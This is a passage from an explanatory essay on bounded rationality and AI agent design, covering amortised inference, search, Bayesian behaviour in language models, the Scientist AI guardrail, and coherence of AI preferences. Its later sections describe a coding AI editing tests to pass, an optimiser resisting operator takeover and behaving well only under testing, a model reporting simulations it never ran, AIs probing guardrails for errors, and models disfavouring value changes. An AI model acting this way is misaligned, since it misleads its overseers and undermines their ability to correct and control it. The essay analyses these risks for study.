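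The auction takes only slightly more time to run than the hypotheses themselves, and far less than the logical induction algorithm. But learning can be very slow. In the paper's example of an allowance, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n × i²) in round n. If an established hypothesis always bids 0.5, the tenth hypothesis on the list needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid it. A larger allowance would shorten the wait, but the theory still guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. The agent also considers only the immediate reward from each choice, so it doesn't plan ahead.

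### Whether bounded optimality only moves the problem

Oesterheld and colleagues object that bounded optimality moves the hard decision from the agent to its designer. The agent just runs its program, but the designer has to find that program among an enormous number of alternatives. The designer's computing power is limited too, so we could ask what would make the designer rational, and the regress would start again.

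Bounded optimality doesn't make the underlying problem easy, as the objection says, but it can help by moving the problem from the agent to its designer. The designer can spend months on a choice that the agent would have to make in seconds, and can use a much larger computer. The designer also needs to do this work only once. For example, the mail sorter's designer computes the best sequence of networks in advance, and the machine then uses it for millions of letters.

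Russell and Subramanian also consider a designer who learns from experience, learning a network for each running time and estimating its accuracy from examples. If each network's accuracy is within 1 percentage point of the best possible, and each estimate is within half a point of the truth, the share of letters the resulting program sorts correctly is at most 2 percentage points below that of the bounded-optimal program. This bound assumes that future letters resemble past ones. If they change, the best program may change too, and an agent that learns may have to rewrite itself repeatedly.

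For most agents, no such bound is available. A designer can still run two programs on the same machine and see which gets better results, without asking which is closer to exact Bayesian reasoning. Comparing results matters because a program that breaks the axioms of expected utility can do much better than any feasible program that obeys them, as Camara's greedy algorithm does. But a program that wins many such comparisons could still be far from the best one the machine can run, and the designer would usually have no way to tell.

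## Agent architectures that trade exactness for speed

An agent's designer can do much of the computation in advance, leave it until the agent has to decide, or restrict the agent to models that need little of it. Researchers already disagreed about this in the 1980s. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, recount that until about the middle of that decade most designers used symbolic planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Critics, the best known being the roboticist Rodney Brooks, objected that such planning is intractable and therefore of little use to an agent that must act in real time. They also argued that much everyday behaviour comes from simple reactions to the surroundings. Brooks built robots from layers of reactions, such as one for avoiding obstacles and another for wandering about.

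Tom Bylander later confirmed the critics' point about intractability by proving that planning is PSPACE-complete even if the agent can see the whole state of the world and every action has a predictable effect. But Matthew Ginsberg pointed out in 1989 that purely reactive robots have a problem too. A complete set of reactions is a table with an action for every situation, and 300 yes-or-no sensor readings make 2³⁰⁰ situations. A robot can store a table that large only if its entries follow some compact pattern, and in most possible tables they don't. According to Schut and Wooldridge, the dispute led to hybrid designs that combine reactions with reasoning. Many current designs also combine the two, but they learn most of their reactions from data.

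### Amortised inference

In amortised inference, a designer trains a neural network once, and the network then estimates posteriors quickly. The designer needs a model that can simulate hidden causes y together with the evidence x they produce. The training program runs the model many times and adjusts the network q to minimise

average over simulated pairs (x, y) of −log q(y | x)

Suppose the program simulates 10,000 of the doctor's patients. Of these, 585 test positive, and 90 of the 585 are sick. If the network gives everyone who tests positive a probability q of disease, these patients contribute

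−90 × log q − 495 × log(1 − q)

to the total loss. This is lowest at q = 90/585, or 15.4%, which is the exact posterior. The network has learned it without ever calculating P(E). In general, the average loss is a constant plus the average KL divergence from the exact posterior to the network's answer, so a network that minimised it perfectly would give the exact posterior for all evidence that can occur. (Ordinary variational inference instead searches for a new approximation each time evidence arrives.)

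Training is worth the cost only if the agent will face enough queries. If training takes time T, each later answer takes time a, and calculating an answer from scratch takes time c, the two methods break even after

N = T / (c − a)

queries. Suppose a sampling program needs 60 seconds per patient, while a network takes 1,000 hours to train and a hundredth of a second per patient after that. The network breaks even after 3,600,000/59.99, or about 60,000 patients. For a million patients, sampling would take almost two years of computing and the network 42 days, nearly all of it training. But if the disease keeps changing and the hospital has to retrain the network after every 50,000 patients, the network never pays for itself. The hospital might still want it for emergencies, because the slow part is over before the patient arrives.

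The network's answers can be wrong because it is too small, training stopped too early, or real patients differ from simulated ones. Rare evidence is a particular problem. If one patient in a billion has a certain combination of symptoms, ten million simulated patients will probably not include it, and getting it wrong barely affects the average loss. The network still gives an answer for that patient, with no indication that it is a guess.

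Sampling can correct some of these errors. The network proposes explanations, and the program weights each one by the model's joint probability of the explanation and the evidence, divided by the probability with which the network proposed it. For the one-in-a-billion disease on which likelihood weighting failed, a network that proposes the disease half the time gives about half of the samples a positive weight. But the correction can't help if the network never proposes the true explanation.

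Amortisation avoids the cost of doing each calculation afresh, which Cooper's theorem concerns, but it doesn't avoid Dagum and Luby's theorem on approximation. In the Bayesian network with the biased coin, the coin's posterior is 1 if a formula is unsatisfiable and almost 0 otherwise. If every possible clause is given its own switch and counts only when that switch is on, a single fixed Bayesian network covers every 3-SAT formula with a given number of variables, and the evidence selects the formula. With 300 variables, this takes about 36 million switches. A neural network that always estimated the coin's posterior to within 0.49 would decide in a single pass whether any of these formulas is satisfiable. The usual conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, is that no family of polynomial-size neural networks can do this. If so, an amortised network of feasible size must be badly wrong on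 some evidence, however it is trained.

### Learned policies and search at decision time

A designer can amortise planning in the same way. The training program runs a slow planner in many situations s, records the action a* that it chooses, and trains a policy π to minimise the average of −log π(a* | s). (Reinforcement learning can also train a policy directly from rewards, without a planner to copy.)

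The sparse-sampling planner described earlier needed about three million simulated steps to look five steps ahead. At a million steps a second, a warehouse robot would take three seconds to decide. Suppose the designer runs this planner in 500,000 situations, which takes 1.5 million seconds, and then spends another 500,000 seconds training a policy on the results. If the policy answers in a millisecond, it will have saved those two million seconds of computation after about 667,000 decisions. A robot that decides once a second makes that many in under eight days, although the planner would be too slow for that robot anyway.

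A policy trained on the results of search can play chess well without searching. Sunehag cites a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built in 2024. They trained it on about 15 billion move values from a chess engine's search, and it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. Its input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.

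Chess programs also use endgame tables, which store the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. These need no search and make no errors, but a widely used set takes about 150 gigabytes for up to six pieces and about 17 terabytes for seven. A neural network is much smaller because it generalises across positions, but generalising also causes it to make mistakes.

A policy's mistakes can also compound. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of the situations the planner would reach. In a 100-step task, the robot loses one step on average if each error wastes only one step. But if an error leads to situations missing from the training data, and the robot never recovers, it loses about 37 steps on average. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy. The policy controls the robot, the planner chooses an action for each situation the robot reaches, and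 the program adds these choices to the training data. This requires running the planner many more times during training.

A learned policy avoids the exponential growth of search with depth, at least when the agent has to act. But no small learned policy can be nearly optimal in every POMDP, because some POMDPs have no nearly optimal plan with a short description.

### Search guided by learned judgement

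DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go in 2017, combines a network with search. For each position s, the network gives a probability P(s, a) to each move a and estimates who will win. The search then repeatedly explores the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the move there. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

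Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times.

| Move | P | Times tried | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The search tries B next, although A has done better so far. It won't try C until it has visited the position about 300,000 times. The delay saves a lot of work if C is a blunder, but if C is a winning sacrifice that the network has rated too low, a search of ordinary length won't find it.

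Search also improves the network. It usually chooses a better move than the network's first guess, so the network is trained to predict the search's choice and the game's winner, and the improved network then guides the next search. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that AlphaZero starts from short rules, with no human games, and ends up with a large network that plays at a superhuman level. Classical information theory implies that it has learned almost nothing, because an observer with unlimited computation could work everything out from the rules. Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data. Their account also shows that amortisation can fail even when a short program generates the data. If a pseudorandom number generator is secure, no polynomial-time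 learner without its secret seed can find a pattern in its output to store.

Some computation is still worth doing when the agent chooses an action. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 using its network alone. At those ratings, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Learned judgement also reduces the amount of search needed. In its 2018 match against the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

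Hybrids don't examine the whole tree of possible games. But deciding who wins at chess, generalised to boards of any size, provably takes exponential time, so a fast hybrid must misjudge some positions on large enough boards. Even if these positions are rare, an opponent can look for them. In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. A strong amateur then beat KataGo with the same strategy, which relied on KataGo misjudging large circular groups of stones.

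### Whether language models update like Bayesians

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a fixed trained model inside a loop that observes, reasons and acts. The weights hold the amortised part of the agent's computation, while written reasoning and calls to other programs add computation for the case at hand.

Language models learn to predict the next word by minimising the same loss, −log q, as the medical network. *Everything Is Prediction* explains why this could make them approximately Bayesian. If the training texts come from many hidden sources z, the best possible prediction is

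P(next word | text) = sum over z of P(next word | z) × P(z | text)

This includes a posterior over the sources, so an ideal predictor would have to update on the text, at least implicitly. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* makes a similar argument about models that learn a new task from examples in their input. A Bayesian predictor by definition adapts fastest on average across the training tasks, so training pushes the network towards Bayesian prediction.

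Real models only partly fit this description. One test is whether a model's current prediction equals the average it expects of its next one, as a Bayesian's must. Suppose an agent starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, then sees seven heads in ten tosses. It now gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. Its probability of heads on the toss after that will rise to 9/13 if the next toss is heads and fall to 8/13 if it is tails. The average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13, which equals the current 2/3. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which language models broke this rule on similar data. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, their predictions also change with the order of the examples, which should make no difference.

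*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Atkinson, 2025) found that larger and more capable language models updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem, across five model families that had only been pretrained. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in games with hidden information, models' updates correlated less with Bayesian ones as play went on.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn a simulated traveller's preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the traveller chose. There were 624 possible travellers, few enough for a program to compute the exact posterior. After the fifth round, that program predicted choices on new flights with 81% accuracy, compared with 37% to 58% for eight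 language models, 47% for people and 33% for guessing. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the models further, making two versions of each. One version learned from the traveller's true choices, and the other learned from the Bayesian program's guesses, which were often wrong.

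| Model | Original | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the guesses probably worked better than training on the true choices because the guesses depended only on evidence that the model had also been given. In the first round, the true choice depends on preferences that nobody could know yet.

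*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the inside of the Gemma models. The model trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the exact program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices. Linear readouts recovered an approximate posterior over the traveller's preferences from the middle layers of the Bayesian-trained model. Copying these internal beliefs into the other model closed only part of the gap in agreement, so the two models also differed in how they turned beliefs into choices.

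These are small models that answered without written reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal tested newer models with and without written reasoning. In one task, a model chose from six kinds of experiment to identify which of eight invented proteins it was studying. It was given the prior and how likely each result was. In the other task, the model played Twenty Questions about animals, and they checked its beliefs against its own judgements of how likely each answer was.

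Without reasoning, all five models updated badly on both tasks, and ended up giving the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, the models' posteriors in the protein task were almost exact, and one model, Gemma 4 31B, did as well as the Bayesian agent. In Twenty Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

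A harder version of the protein task required integrals with no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly described the integrals as intractable, but reported results from simulations it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working sampling program and matched the Bayesian agent. This shows that a model can choose a suitable approximate method, although the problem was fairly easy for sampling because it had only eight hypotheses.

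Coherence also depends on whether the model answers related questions in the same conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring at least 90% or at least 95% on a review site, and checked whether bets based on each set of answers would guarantee a loss. When each question was in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets were incoherent for almost every model and type of error. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An agent that runs many separate conversations therefore needs a shared record of its beliefs.

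A language model can solve more problems if it writes out its reasoning. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only a narrow class of problems in one pass, but that with polynomially many written steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. If P ≠ NP, exact inference in general still can't be done in polynomial time. Running code doesn't remove this limit, because the code is subject to it too.

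### Matching effort to difficulty

An agent with a limited budget should think longer about harder problems. Filbry and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often computed the correct posterior and then wrote thousands of words rechecking it.

Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, give the example of an agent asked to replace one email icon on a web page with another that is already there. This is a two-line edit, but a capable agent may spend minutes rereading the whole project first. They measure the waste as

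(actual cost − lowest sufficient cost) / lowest sufficient cost

so a score of 4 means that the agent spent five times what it needed.

To reduce unnecessary reading, Yin and Feng have the agent estimate which files the task requires, make the edit, and look further only if a check fails. This method succeeded on all 121 simulated edits. It cost 85% less than a policy that gathered as much context as possible, and used 91% fewer tokens, the word-sized units that models process. It cost 16% less than a stronger policy that already adapted its reading to the task. The simulation assumed that every policy could make the edit, and Yin and Feng chose the prices of files and tokens themselves. In a smaller test, GPT-4o edited a real software library and had to pass its test suite. There was less unnecessary reading in this test, and the new method was again the cheapest and fastest. Yin and Feng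 stress that they have not measured how much any deployed agent wastes.

An agent that doubles its computation budget after each failed attempt doesn't need an accurate estimate of the problem's difficulty, which no program can always provide. Its total computation stays below four times the smallest budget that would have worked. However, the agent needs a reliable way to check each result. Tests can reveal a faulty software edit, but a wrong posterior usually looks no different from a right one, so an agent doing inference has less evidence for deciding whether to continue.

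### Models restricted to keep inference exact

A designer who wants exact posteriors can restrict the model instead. Probabilistic circuits, which include the sum-product networks that Hoifung Poon and Pedro Domingos introduced in 2011, build a large distribution from distributions over single variables. Each step either multiplies distributions that share no variables or takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables.

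The detective's two suspects, who are either both guilty or both innocent, need only a small circuit:

0.5 × [A guilty] × [B guilty] + 0.5 × [A innocent] × [B innocent]

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not. To find the probability that A is guilty, we set both of B's brackets to 1, which adds up the possibilities for B, and get 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0.5. The same method gives any posterior as the ratio of the results of two passes through the circuit. At a billion operations a second, one pass through a circuit with ten million connections takes about a hundredth of a second.

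Compiling a Bayesian network into an arithmetic circuit can produce an exponentially large circuit. A learning program can avoid this by fitting a circuit of limited size directly to data. Cooper's theorem then does not apply, because the agent never has to perform inference on an arbitrary network. The agent's posteriors are exact for the circuit, but the circuit may be a poor model of the world. So far, circuits have generally modelled images and text less accurately than neural networks have.

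Some simple distributions don't fit into any small circuit. Suppose a host seats n guests in n chairs at random, and the circuit has a yes-or-no variable for each pair of guest and chair. This distribution is easy to sample by shuffling place cards, and each guest has a 1/n chance of getting each chair. But we could use a circuit for it to compute the permanent of any n × n matrix. We would replace every "guest i is in chair j" bracket with the matrix entry a_ij, set every "guest i is not in chair j" bracket to 1, and multiply the result by n!. Because the circuit contains no subtraction, a 1982 theorem of Jerrum and Snir implies that it has exponential size. Allowing negative weights wouldn't reduce it to polynomial size either, because of the proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI published in November 2026.

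Choosing can also remain hard when inference is easy. Finding the most probable explanation in a probabilistic circuit is NP-hard unless the circuit also ensures that at most one input to each weighted average is above zero for any complete assignment of values to its variables.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and others proposed Scientist AI in 2025, which would use amortised inference to make AI safer. It would have no goals of its own, and would estimate the probability that statements about the world are true. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm is too high.

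*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. Most of the training data record who made a claim, so "the bridge is safe" becomes "the engineer wrote that the bridge is safe". Whether the bridge is safe is then a hidden variable, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that it is. A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might be relevant to a question, and the predictor can average over them. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

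More computation should make this design safer because the training objective has a single best solution, the exact posterior, and more training brings the predictor closer to it. In a reward-maximising agent, more computation can instead help the agent find ways of getting reward that its designers never wanted, such as tampering with the reward signal. Averaging over theories also makes the predictor cautious. Suppose two theories are equally probable given the data, and a proposed action has a 20% chance of causing a disaster under one and none under the other. A system that settles on a single theory may estimate the risk as zero. The exact posterior gives a risk of 10%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action.

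Training will stop before it reaches the exact posterior, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect predictors:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among predictors with about the same training loss, R is the largest share that are dangerous before training favours any of them. C is the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious plot would need many false reports of safety that are consistent with each other. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences.

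The bound depends heavily on C, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a disaster requires 50 false reports of safety, each with an independent 10% chance, so R is 10⁻⁵⁰. If C is a million, the bound is 10⁻⁴⁴. But if training gives the predictor a systematic blind spot that raises each report's chance of being false to 90%, the probability that all 50 are false is about 0.5%, so C is about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Limited computation could cause such a blind spot even if the predictor has no hidden goal. The theorem assumes a limit on C, which Bengio and colleagues support with plausibility arguments.

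They discuss the objection that exact inference is intractable and data are finite. Their claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Short of that limit, they would use safety margins and have the system decline to answer when it is too uncertain. They add that approximation errors alone don't give the predictor an incentive to influence the world. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about hidden goals, but a guardrail that underestimates a risk by mistake also lets the harm through. Their guarantee doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, misuse, adversarial questions, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

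Declining to answer helps only if the system can detect when its estimate is poor. The predictor's search may have missed the theory under which an action is dangerous, just as the random walk among white images never reached the black ones, and its estimates could then look precise. The theorem of Dagum and Luby limits how informative an error range can be if it must be both always valid and fast to compute. In their hard cases the posterior is either 1 or almost 0, so any valid range that excluded one of these values would reveal whether a formula is satisfiable. If P ≠ NP, a fast guardrail with valid ranges must therefore sometimes report that the risk could be anything from almost 0 to 1, and block the action.

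More computation also only brings the predictor closer to the posterior given its prior and data, and that posterior could itself miss a danger. Like other amortised designs, Scientist AI avoids exact inference on each question, but approximating the posterior with guaranteed accuracy is still computationally hard. This matters more for a guardrail than for most predictors, because an AI trying to get past it has a reason to look for its errors, as the program that beat KataGo did. Bengio and colleagues don't answer the empirical question of how often a guardrail would have to block harmless actions to stay safe. They specify what the step that labels the training data must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it.

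## Whether a bounded AI would still act like a utility maximiser

None of the feasible designs in the previous section calculates the expected utility of every action and picks the highest, but they might still behave as if they did. Similarly, a fielder can get to roughly where a high ball will land without solving any equations, by running so that the ball seems to rise at a steady rate. Most worries about advanced AI concern its behaviour, so whether it acts like a utility maximiser matters more than whether it does the calculation.

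Intractability directly limits only what an agent can calculate. If we fix a utility function in advance, intractability also limits how the agent can behave, because an agent that always chose the best action for that function would have solved the same hard problem, whatever method it used. But an agent that follows rules that are easy to compute could still behave in a way that fits some utility function.

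### The exploitation argument

Stephen Omohundro published an influential argument in 2008 that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. It starts from a theorem that an agent acts this way if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness.* The agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
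- *Continuity.* If it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, but not if the chance is low enough.
- *Independence.* If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third option instead.

The argument is that an agent that breaks an axiom will accept a series of trades, known as a money pump, that guarantees it a loss. Developers and competition would eliminate AIs that lose money this way, so the remaining AIs would satisfy the axioms.

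One problem is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of a certain disaster, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a trillion. The agent violates continuity, but its penny eliminates the risk, and it isn't certain to lose. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also disputes the case for completeness. He argues that an agent that can't compare some options can avoid money pumps by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

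Competition probably doesn't remove every exploitable pattern either. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X by two votes to one each time. Companies survive this because a cycle does harm only if someone can exploit it. A fraudster can also cheat a perfectly coherent agent by lying to it, so developers might do better to train an AI to detect fraud than to remove its last few cycles.

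The conclusion also has almost no content unless we know something about the utility function. Suppose an agent pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for the original apple. We can describe it as maximising a utility function that gives the highest value to a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't use the theorem to predict what an AI will do until we add assumptions about what it values.

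A weaker version of the argument holds despite these objections. Training and competition probably make AIs' choices more consistent in situations that come up often, especially where someone could gain from their inconsistencies.

### What it costs to avoid or find a money pump

Suppose a hospital's purchasing AI compares contracts for surgical gloves using a quick rule. If one contract delivers more than two days sooner, the AI picks it. Otherwise it picks the one with fewer defects.

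| Contract | Delivery time | Defective gloves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 day | 3% |
| B | 3 days | 2% |
| C | 5 days | 1% |

The AI prefers B to A and C to B, because each has fewer defects than the one before and arrives only two days later. But it prefers A to C, because A arrives four days sooner. If it will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers, a trader can take it from A to B to C and back to A, and collect $3 each cycle.

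The AI could avoid cycles by giving each contract a score, such as the delivery time in days plus the percentage of defects, and choosing the lowest. But a score that is quick to compute may be a poor guide to what the hospital needs. For example, always choosing the contract with the lowest serial number would prevent cycles but ignore those needs. Camara's theorem shows that an agent with limited computation can sometimes do much better by breaking the axioms.

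The designer could instead keep a more complicated rule and check it for cycles. With 1,000 contracts there are about 500,000 pairs, and once the AI has compared them all, a program can find any cycle in a fraction of a second. But if a contract has 300 optional clauses, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible contracts, and a cycle can be very hard to find.

Suppose an AI chooses among contracts that each come in gold, silver and bronze versions. It ranks contracts with different clauses in a fixed order, and normally ranks the versions of one contract gold, silver, bronze. But if a contract's clauses, read as true or false values for the variables of a certain 3-SAT formula, satisfy that formula, the AI prefers gold to silver, silver to bronze, and bronze to gold. Its preferences therefore contain a cycle exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A designer who wants to prove that there is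 no cycle must solve 3-SAT, and so must a trader who wants to find one.

The trader needs only one cycle, so the designer has to rule out all of them. A trader who had tampered with the AI's training might have planted one. But searching at random for a rare cycle may not be profitable. If one triple of contracts in a million forms a cycle, and testing a triple costs one cent, finding a cycle costs about $10,000 on average. The trader would have to take the AI round the cycle more than 3,333 times to make a profit. An AI that refuses to pay for anything it has already given up would stop after two swaps, although its preferences would still contain the cycle.

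### Learned heuristics with some search

In the short LessWrong post *Mechanistic Utility Maximisers are Infeasible*, DragonGod argues that finding the best action for any non-trivial goal in the real world takes more computation than any physically possible machine could perform. On this view, real agents must rely mostly on learned heuristics, with some planning for particular tasks. DragonGod admits to relying on intuition about exponential growth, and hardness theorems don't prove the claim because they describe the worst case. The claim is still plausible, since nobody can compute perfect play even in chess.

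Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* makes this view more precise. A direct optimiser, such as AIXI, searches for the best action in each situation, while an amortised one relies on a learned policy. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best action, but an amortised one would only predict perfectly what kind of solution its training data would contain. Millidge imagines asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves the problem of aligning AI with human values. No such book is in the training data, so a better model would only imitate more accurately what people now guess such a book would contain.

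Millidge thinks this distinction explains much of the disagreement between older theories of AI risk, which describe direct optimisers, and shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022. Shard theory describes a trained agent as a collection of "shards", which are learned influences on its decisions that become active in different situations. In this view, reward shapes an agent's habits during training but doesn't necessarily become its goal.

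Suppose developers reward a coding AI whenever its program passes a set of tests. A direct optimiser of this reward would edit the tests as soon as it worked out that this was easier than fixing the program, even if it had never done so before. An amortised agent would probably edit them only if it had earned reward for something similar in training.

Millidge expects advanced AI to combine direct and amortised optimisation but rely mainly on the amortised kind, and points out that people act from habit when tired or distracted but can plan when a problem is new and important. In *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, DragonGod prefers to treat direct and amortised optimisation as ends of a spectrum.

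Amortised training might also produce a network that does direct optimisation internally, if search is the best way to get the right answers. Millidge thought this would be difficult for networks that process each input in a fixed number of steps, but that search could still develop across many steps if a model can write notes to itself. Reasoning models now write such notes at length.

### Whether an approximation is close enough

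DragonGod is still unsure whether such hybrids come closer to maximising a simple utility function as they become more capable. If they do, the usual worries about goal-directed AI may apply long before the hybrids maximise anything exactly. A chess program can't always find the best move, but we can predict that it will beat a grandmaster and won't give away its queen for nothing. Similarly, money, computing power and not being switched off would help with almost any long-term goal, and an AI wouldn't need perfect calculations to discover this.

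In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one commenter argues that an AI must stay coherent to solve new problems through long chains of reasoning, and that companies are deliberately training AIs to do this. Another points out that a more intelligent agent could permanently disempower a more coherent one if the gap in intelligence were large enough.

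However, an AI can stay coherent during a task without having a single lasting goal. It could spend a month building a program for one customer and then help that customer's competitor just as diligently. The most serious scenarios require either a goal that persists across tasks or one task broad enough to make taking control useful. The second commenter's point is harder to answer, because an AI with inconsistent goals could still do great harm while pursuing one of them.

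### Generalisation, side effects and oversight

The two views lead to different predictions. Suppose an AI runs a dam and was rewarded in training for the amount of electricity it produced. In a drought worse than any in its training, a direct optimiser with an accurate model of the river would find a new schedule that produces as much power as possible. An agent that relies on learned heuristics would adapt its old habits, which might work badly in ways that are hard to foresee.

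The direct optimiser is more likely than the agent with learned habits to cause extreme side effects. If cutting off water to farms downstream increased output by 0.1%, the direct optimiser would do so, since farms don't appear in its utility function. The agent with learned habits might keep supplying them because it had always done so in training. But if cutting off the farms had earned it more reward, training would have reinforced that habit instead.

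The two kinds of agent also respond differently to oversight. If the direct optimiser expects to produce 100 units of power when left alone and 40 when the operators take over, it will give up as much as 60 units to stop them. It may also behave well during tests so that the operators leave it in control, which would make good results weak evidence that it is safe. An agent that acts on learned habits will resist only if training encouraged something similar, such as working around obstacles. Testing this agent in representative situations is more informative, though it reveals less about how the agent would act in unusual ones.

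Millidge argues that the safety of a direct optimiser depends entirely on its reward function, whereas designers can also influence an amortised agent through its training data. He expects amortised agents to be safer, to behave much as they did before, and to have fewer sudden jumps in ability. A hybrid of the two may lose some of this safety, because a planner that searches for actions a learned network rates highly may find unusual ones that the network overrates.

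### How coherent AI preferences are

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models have the consistent preferences that a utility maximiser would need. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Preferences are inconsistent if they form a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, because two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cyclic. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%, though even 1% would mean about 200,000 cycles among 500 outcomes. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

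Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. This fits the prediction that more capable AIs will object to changes in their values, but the experiment recorded only stated preferences and didn't show the models resisting any change.

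In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were answering questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.60. For professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. The more capable models also tended to avoid longer versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more than longer versions of creative ones. Developers have little reason to train this preference on purpose, so consistent preferences aren't necessarily the ones developers intended.

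Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a stricter test in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of the same 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as a worse one. On average, models met this standard for 59.5% of outcome-statement pairs, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, met it for 80.1%. Yet when that model compared the versions directly with each other, it agreed with the intended order 98.2% of the time.

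A comparison fails if there is even one reversal among its seven versions. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a reversal, about 61% of comparisons would pass, close to the actual average. The result is compatible with mostly ordered preferences. But Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with model size, contrary to *Utility Engineering*. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The smallest rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, well above the 41.3% of the largest without reasoning. This suggests that extra computation at the time of choice can make preferences more consistent.

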